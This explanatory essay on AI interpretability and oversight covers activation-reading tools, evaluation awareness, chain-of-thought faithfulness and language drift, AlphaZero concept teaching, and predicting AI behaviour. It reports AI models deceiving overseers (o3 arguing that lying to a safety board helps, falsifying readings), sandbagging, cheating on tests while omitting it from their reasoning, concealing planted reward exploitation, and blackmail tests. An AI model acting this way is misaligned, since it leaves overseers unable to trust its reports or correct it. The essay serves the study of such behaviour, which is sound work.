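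The most convincing check on the descriptions came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. If the descriptions had been merely plausible, they probably would not have led the researchers to this data.

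However, the descriptions contain some invented claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. They could check these claims against the passage, but nobody can check claims about the model's thinking that way. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it might draw a conclusion that the original model never drew.

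The computation required is another limit. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so describing a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a longer transcript, and auditors often study longer ones.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is cheaper and gives a simpler reading: a list of words that a pattern of activations disposes the model to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July. Suppose someone changes the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and word $t$ very slightly. The activations in the final layer then change too, both at that word and at later words $t'$. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much. The researchers averaged these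 tables over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

To read a pattern of activations, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged across texts, the result leaves out effects specific to one text and shows what the pattern generally makes the model more likely to say.

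One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would become 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

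They repeated this with 50 questions that have an unspoken middle step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals in the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers in the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the direction for "ant" simply contained a little of "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

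Success rates varied widely between subjects. In another test, the researchers made one swap, such as "China" for "France", across several questions about the country's capital, language and continent. These swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or it represents them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

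### A small workspace

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns the lens finds work like a global workspace. This idea comes from a theory in neuroscience, on which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once and handles the rest automatically. (They take no position on whether models have experiences.)

The workspace is small. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. The number of separate ideas is lower than 25 because related words appear together. After the word "shark", for example, the lens also shows "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace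 theory, had suspected this. They contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

A part of a representation that holds little of its variance can still have a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the workspace, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the workspace part for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest.

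They also removed most of the workspace by deleting the ten most active directions at every word across a band of layers, sparing words that the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, find an answer in a passage and judge whether a review was positive. But on questions like the one about the spider, its accuracy fell almost to zero in the most severe version. It also became worse than the much smaller Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to hold in the workspace.

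Anthropic's public summary of this was that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions." The loss wasn't limited to higher-order functions, since the model also became worse at recalling trivia. Gurnee and colleagues admit they can't predict which tasks need the workspace.

Some behaviour bypasses the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It used the line's length to break the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer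 from 46 to 65.

This is the lens's most serious limit as a safety tool. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace too, if training had reinforced it enough. The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens. In one transcript, "blackmail" appeared as "black". A plan with no one-word name might not appear in any recognisable form.

Nanda and two junior researchers tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. They built it from only 25 texts, and he reports in his commentary that this took few resources and was fairly easy. They reproduced several results, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the sceptic's explanation could still be right for that model. Nanda thinks mistakes, easy questions or a weaker model could explain the failures, and the original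 evidence convinced him that models have some working memory of this kind.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Auditors have used these tools to look for evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents, in its output or only internally, that it is being tested. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its auditors ran the blackmail test on it. The model declined to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

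Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to measure how common this is. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether the description referred to being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions was judged to refer to being tested.

To measure how often the method flags transcripts when nobody is testing the model, the researchers applied it to real coding sessions. It flagged 2 of 50 (4 percent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.

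The noise floor is uncertain because it is based on only 50 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent. A score just above 5 percent on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence. Some scores were much higher. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports Anthropic's figures of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1 percent on real conversations.

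The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If false alarms are independent, a floor of 4 percent means about one description in 1,200 is a false alarm, and sampling 500 tokens from each transcript would raise the floor to about 34 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

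The measure of test awareness worked well for comparisons. When researchers rewrote test questions to look like real requests, such as turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. When they added a pattern of activations associated with being tested, measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried.

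The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than appeared openly in the model's output, because the 50 random tokens often did not include any of the sentence that expressed it. The noise floor estimates only false alarms, and the researchers have no similar estimate of misses.

The Jacobian lens gives partly independent support. Gurnee and colleagues scored moments in Opus 4.6's transcripts by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation". A moment that the autoencoder had flagged scored higher than one it had not about 85 percent of the time. They also deleted directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test. The model called the situation a test in 3 percent of runs instead of 71 percent and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

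Nanda doubts that this experiment is as clean as it looks, because deleting the directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test". A model that hasn't written "this is a test" will reason differently from then on. If the lens showed evaluation awareness that a model had not mentioned, his confidence that the model was aware would rise by "a moderate amount."

### Testing the tools on a known secret

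To find out what a tool misses, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. Anthropic made one by training a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

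Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents different tools to discover the secret. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. It had little chance to learn that idea because its training texts did not include the invented documents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed even without access to the training data, because its descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. But this depended on which layer the autoencoder read, and those trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connects them.

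Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on a model with the same kind of secret. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even on unrelated prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the secret.

Nanda was very impressed by this result but questions how far it applies to ordinary models. He writes in his commentary that training a model on a narrow subject tends to keep that subject present in its internal processing all the time. A secret that researchers plant this way may therefore be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

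Comparing the tools can't settle what they miss either. In one comparison, an AI agent judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with a natural language autoencoder, and on the other two it did clearly worse with the lens. But most of the reference answers came from earlier work with natural language autoencoders, so those answers left out anything the autoencoders had missed.

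### Assurance or leads

Researchers disagree about whether such tools can ever give assurance that a model is safe, or can only give investigators leads. Amodei was optimistic in his April 2025 essay, where he hoped for something like a brain scan for AI and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Others were more cautious. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey that Lee Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025, concluded that the methods needed conceptual and practical improvements before the field could deliver many of its benefits. That May, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, but recommended it as one layer of defence among several.

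The new tools of 2026 have not changed his mind about reliability. In his commentary he expects the Jacobian lens to be good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less good for confirming them. He predicts that it will miss important things and produce many false alarms, and says that "basically no existing interpretability technique" avoids this. The lens's inventors agree that watching the workspace is not enough to ensure that a model is safe. Axios reports that Hubinger, in his September 2026 remark on auditing, gave interpretability as an example of the new techniques that auditing needs. That is a reason to develop interpretability tools, but it doesn't imply that the present ones give assurance.

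A hypothetical example shows the difference between leads and assurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden harmful aim, and a tool raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the harmless ones. If the tool detects 80 percent of harmful aims, an alarm raises the probability of such an aim from 10 to 47 percent, and no alarm lowers it to about 2 percent. If the tool detects only 20 percent, an alarm still raises the probability to 18 percent, but no alarm lowers it only to 9 percent. An alarm is therefore worth investigating in both cases, but the absence of one is reassuring only if the detection rate is high, and nobody knows that rate for the aims of real models.

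The best argument that assurance is possible comes from the experiments in which researchers removed Sonnet 4.5's workspace. Without it, the model could hardly combine several facts in a way it hadn't practised, unless it wrote the steps down where people could read them. A model needs this kind of reasoning to invent a new plan to deceive its developers, so auditors who could read the whole workspace might catch most new plans. They would still miss deception that had become a habit, and the present lens reads only part of the workspace.

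The two sides also apply different standards. Amodei's goal was to detect most problems, and tools with a high, well-measured detection rate could meet it. Ruling out a disastrous act is a much higher standard. To meet even Amodei's standard, developers would have to measure how often their tools miss secrets that nobody planted.

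## Whether a system's explanations are true and can be understood

People can ask a model why it did something instead of reading its activations. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that advanced AI would be unable to explain some of its decisions accurately, which he called unexplainability. He also argued that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations, which he called incomprehensibility.

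### Can a short explanation be accurate?

Yampolskiy's formal definitions of "unexplainable" and "incomprehensible" cover the same decisions. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. The looser versions above are more useful because they separate accuracy from comprehensibility, and an explanation can have one without the other. A simple explanation may be false, and an exact one may be a list of 32 billion numbers that nobody can understand.

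His main argument is that no explanation of a large network's decision can be both accurate and understandable. The decision depends on billions of numbers. An explanation that includes them all is just a copy of the network and helps nobody understand it, while a shorter one is inaccurate because it leaves out things that contributed. He imagines a network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. If the bank explains a refusal by citing only the two most important facts, it ignores the other 98, and those two alone might have led to a different decision.

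An explanation can leave things out and still be true. Suppose a bank's program gives points for each of 100 facts about an applicant, adds them up, and approves the loan if the total is at least zero. An applicant gets −3 for a low income and −4 for large debts. If the other 98 facts can add at most 5 points, the total can't rise above −2, so the income and debts fully account for the refusal. If the other facts can add as many as 9 points, the total could reach 2, so the income and debts don't fully account for the refusal.

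Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on who wants it. The applicant wants to know what to change, and the two facts are enough for that. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know about the other 98, since one of them might be a postcode that stands in for race. Such limits are much harder to work out for a large network than for a program that adds points, because the effect of one number in a network depends on many others.

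Yampolskiy supports the dilemma with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model and data behind them. The counting argument is correct for summaries that preserve everything, but an explanation only has to preserve what matters to the decision. Trained networks are also far from random. For example, a few lines of trigonometry explain nearly everything that the small network from earlier does when it adds modulo 113.

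He adds that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but its decisions would then be worse. This may be true, but a bank might still accept slightly worse lending in return for reasons it can defend in court. How much worse the decisions would be depends on the particular system and can't be worked out from the compression argument.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. If decisions correspond to true statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But this argument treats an explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A doctor can explain why she chose a treatment without proving that it was the best one. An account of how a computer reached its decision always exists,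 because the calculation is finite and someone could record every step. But the length of that record is a problem, as in the original dilemma.

Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility relies more on human limits. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from gets a simplified or false answer, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be larger than the gap between an adult and a child. He suggests that nobody could grasp a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since no person has ever scored so high. That threshold means little, because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how hard an idea is. He also points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Writing things down gets around this limit, which is how mathematicians can follow a 100-page proof, but it wouldn't help with an explanation that would take a thousand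 years to read.

Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable," but his arguments establish this at best for some decisions. Researchers have to test real explanations to find out which decisions those are.

### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence about accuracy concerns chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can seldom observe that reasoning directly, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another and "yes" again when asked the reverse, giving a different plausible argument each time, even though at least one of the arguments must be unsound.

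The best-known test plants a hint:

1. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. They ask again and add a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions that the hint played a part.

The score is the share of switches to the hinted answer for which the model mentions the hint. If the hint favours D, and the model switches to D on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of them, it scores 25 percent. Some models change their answers at random, so researchers also count switches to options that the hint didn't favour. If the model switches to A on 20 questions and to C on another 20, then perhaps 20 of the 200 switches to D also happened by chance.

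Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent. Further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved the scores at first, but they levelled off while still low.

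An earlier study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), had more encouraging results. It tested R1 and two other reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the study found them substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but it tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer. The two results are compatible, since a model can mention far more of the hints it uses than its predecessors did and still leave out most of them.

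Other researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake or reword it, and then see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed, that half probably made no difference. *Lie to Me* concludes from this work that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the reasoning is built. The score of 25 percent therefore applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on those questions with those hints, and the model may be much more or less faithful when it plans a journey or repairs a program.

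A low score can also have several causes. A model may work backwards from an answer it has already reached, or it may write filler while doing the real computation internally. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measurements that take little compute to tell such faults apart, and checks them on models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. The faults need different remedies, because a developer can ignore filler but could mistake an argument constructed backwards for the model's real reasoning.

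### Reasoning that has to be written down

A model needs almost no reasoning to copy an answer from a hint, so tests that use hints examine chains of thought in the cases where those chains are least informative. On a harder task, the model may have to use its written reasoning because of how language models compute.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, say 60. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but information only moves up through the layers. A calculation of 500 steps, each depending on the one before, therefore doesn't fit into a single pass. The model has to write down intermediate results, which then go back in at the first layer as new input. Similarly, hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers without paper, so the paper will contain the partial products. But a person can multiply 3 by 4 and write nothing, or write something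 irrelevant.

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that a model had to work out before it could use them. The chain of thought nearly always showed the model working them out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a related reason for hope about safety, which is that prompting a model to think out loud makes it more capable and also moves more of the relevant computation into natural language.

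Reading a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal an elaborate plan than a simple choice. A model that has to coordinate twenty steps across several computers probably can't keep all of them out of its written reasoning. But a model with 60 layers may easily decide to mislead slightly in one sentence during a single pass, without writing the decision down. More capable models can do more in a single pass than older ones could, so they can also leave more complex decisions unwritten.

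Even a faithful account can omit what a reader most needs, just as a surgeon might record every incision correctly but not why the patient needed surgery. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use a model's text to track what the model is doing. Models can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if they leave out key factors, and model families differ sharply in this.

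### Words that change their meaning

A model's written reasoning also has to be readable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They looked at a stage of o3's training in which reinforcement learning made it more capable, before it had any safety training.

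As training went on, o3 wrote more about how its tasks might be graded or watched, even when nothing in the task mentioned a grader. It also began to use ordinary words in unusual ways. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", rare at first, became more common and more often referred to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only by reading extensively by hand, because a computer search doesn't show that a familiar word has taken on a new meaning.

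Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, but the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation. In the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". It may have meant only that the model was being tested, but a reader who took it literally would think the model was mistaken about who was testing it.

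Schoen also discusses this vocabulary on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. The episode notes list "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "gloom" and "marinade" among the words that became more frequent. Their use grew even faster on ordinary science questions than on tests of alignment, which suggests that the model did not develop them to hide anything. Their meanings shift with context, so a reader cannot learn a fixed definition for each. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, a Chinese article about the podcast, reports Schoen's estimate that such words have roughly their English meaning a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to define.

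Reinforcement learning might make a model's written reasoning hard to understand in more than one way. The blog post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* suggests that a model's apparent shorthand may imitate the way people abbreviate, and need not be an efficient private code. A reader of the post agreed in part but pointed to o3's phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Repeating a word saves no effort, so the reader thought that o3's language had drifted because nothing in training kept it stable. Schoen gives much the same explanation on the podcast. If they are right, developers could probably correct the drift by rewarding readable English. But that reward wouldn't require the text to be true, and the model might learn to write a pleasant account that has less to do with its reasoning.

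*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives drift an exact definition. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as marks for correct answers.) The paper compares the probability $\pi(z)$ that the model writes a text $z$ with the probability $P(z)$ of the same text in human language, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{P(z)}$$

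A text that is 100 times more likely to come from the model than from a person adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the measure of drift, weighted by how often the model writes it. A fluent but false explanation adds almost nothing, so a model can have either drift or unfaithfulness without the other. The paper leaves open whether mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it too. Apollo found that 0.55 percent of the tokens in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. Such text can be translated, which makes it easier to deal with than "watchers".

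Readers may also understand every word of a chain of thought and still not learn why the model acted. In one test, o3 filled in a private survey about which extra powers it would like. It then had to give a copy to a safety board that would refuse the upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. As Techno 之王 retells it, the model recognised that it was being tested for deception, then argued for pages that it should change its answers anyway. It reasoned that Redwood might need examples of deception to train a detector, so lying would help the experiment. This might be the model's real reason, or an excuse for something it was going to do regardless. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the chain of thought doesn't directly reveal the reason in such cases.

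### When the working says less

A chain of thought can also become less informative by leaving a subject out. In another test, o3 had to record readings that exceeded a permitted limit while under pressure to falsify them. Late in the capability training, it reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9 percent of runs and misbehaved in 95.2 percent. In the released version, those figures were 2.7 and 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, however, reasoning about graders or oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and bad behaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

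More recent models raise the same doubt. According to Techno 之王, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Fable cheated fairly often in tests of hacking skill, but was the least likely of the models tested to mention this in its chain of thought. Schoen thinks Fable has probably learned both to leave things out and to rationalise so well that its chain of thought reflects the excuse.

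Users often see even less of a model's written reasoning than its developers do, because many companies show them only a summary. Techno 之王 describes a paper, *Stolen Thoughts*, in which researchers extracted the original reasoning of several leading models and compared it with such summaries. In one case the model had written that a task was annoying, and the summary instead described excitement about a challenge. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the written reasoning and the final answer diverge in models with downloadable weights.

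Developers could also build models that reason without text. Such a model would feed its last layer's activations straight back into its first layer instead of turning them into a word. This would be more efficient, because choosing one token from 150,000 conveys about 17 bits, while 5,000 activations of 16 bits each can hold 80,000. But the model could then carry out long calculations without writing anything, and the argument about the 60 layers would no longer apply. Observers would depend on tools such as natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English and sometimes add false details. A model that did more of its reasoning within each pass would create a milder version of the same problem, and Techno 之王 describes this trend as already under way.

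### Asking a model about itself

People can ask a model about reasoning it didn't write down, but even an honest answer will be accurate only if the model has some access to its own activations. One model added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths but then described carrying the 1, so it apparently had no such access to its arithmetic.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's models could detect a concept inserted into their internal activations. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an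 injected thought when Lindsey had added none. In the successful cases, the model reported the thought before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the thought from its own words.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activations, the model more often answered that it had meant to write the word, and sometimes gave a made-up reason.

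The experiments are evidence that models have some real but patchy access to their own states. A model that reports a planted thought is probably right, but a model's failure to report one is only weak evidence that none was planted. The thoughts were also artificial and unusually strong, and Opus 4.1 is more than a year old. Yampolskiy notes that people have a similar weakness. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated confidently invented explanations for things they had already done. He takes this as support for the view that no sufficiently complex intelligence can fully explain itself. People also live with inaccurate explanations all the time, and courts and employers check them against other evidence.

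### Teaching chess grandmasters

An accurate explanation may still be too hard to follow. The best experiment on this used AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, which plays chess far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the program that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

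They represented a concept as a direction among AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so they compared the line it chose with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that gave the chosen line a higher score. Suppose three activations are 2, 1 and 5 along the chosen line and 2, 3 and 1 along a rejected one. The direction (0, 0, 1) uses only the third activation and gives the lines scores of 5 and 1, so it separates them. The real search required the chosen line to score higher than several rejected lines at every move.

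This produced a great many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar to people. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways:

- They used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.
- They checked whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20 percent of the relevant positions. It practised on some examples of the concept and took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
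- They checked whether each concept was new, by trying to rebuild it from the patterns of activations that grandmasters' games produce in AlphaZero's network, and then from the patterns that its own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 percent.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive the last two checks.

The grandmasters were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

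| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25 percent of puzzles correct to 47 percent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster had moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. One grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural", and others praised ideas they found hard to spot.

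The improvement is encouraging, but the study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Of 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had no effect and a change in either direction were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to look for odd-looking moves whenever AlphaZero set the puzzle. When the student was a program, Schut and colleagues ruled this out by training another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The researchers argue that players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway, which is plausible but doesn't replace a control group.

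It's also unclear what the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The players learned to find more of the moves, perhaps without being able to explain how. This is less than the complete understanding that Yampolskiy has in mind, though it may be all that a chess player needs. The experiment used only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so it can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

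Other work on chess gives some reason for caution. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But accuracy may fall simply because a network that has nearly selected a move no longer needs to represent who controls the centre.

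### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science." Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the excerpt in which his views appear, from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins.

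People can sometimes verify that a solution is correct even when nobody understands it. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and an experiment can test a prediction whatever theory it came from. Incomprehensibility therefore matters less in practice wherever someone can state exactly what a correct answer would be. Such checks don't help much with advice on running a hospital, where the reasons are a large part of what people have to judge. They also don't satisfy Krenn, who wants to understand the physics as well as get the right result.

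The method that worked with grandmasters may not work in science. Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero experiment, wants to use similar teaching in other fields, but Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Unlike a grandmaster, who can play a good move without giving reasons, a scientist has to justify a method to colleagues.

Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. Mathematicians already do something similar when they divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that different people can check. A physicist who understood every chunk would know that the solution was sound but might still have no idea why it worked.

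## Predicting a system from its design, origin and past behaviour

People can often predict something without following its reasoning. Bostrom argued in 2012 that this might hold even for a superintelligent machine too complex for people to analyse. He described three ways to predict such a machine: from the goal its designers gave it, from the human mind they copied to make it, or from reasons that apply to an agent with almost any goal. Today's developers mostly use a fourth way, extrapolating from a system's past behaviour.

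### From the designers' intentions

If designers can give a machine a goal that it will keep, people can predict that the machine will pursue that goal. They can do this before the machine exists, provided they know who will build it and what the builders want. Greater intelligence helps the prediction, because it makes the machine better at reaching the goal. The prediction covers the result but not the steps the machine will take, a situation researchers call Vingean uncertainty.

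Predicting a system's behaviour from its design depends on whether the designers succeeded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of how they fail. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. One program was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Sometimes a program learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. A program trained to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

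An observer who knew only that the designers wanted watered tomatoes would have predicted the wrong behaviour, but might have foreseen the bucket after reading the reward formula. In the keys example, the formula would not have been enough, because collecting keys was part of earning the reward. The observer would also have needed to know which goal the program had actually learned, and developers of language models face the same problem.

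### From a human original

Bostrom's second method applies to a machine that its makers copy from a person, for example by simulating a particular brain in fine detail. Such a machine might inherit the person's motivations and keep some of them even after its makers greatly increased its intelligence. The person's friends could then predict it much as they predict the person. Bostrom advised caution, because the copying or enhancement could easily corrupt the inherited values.

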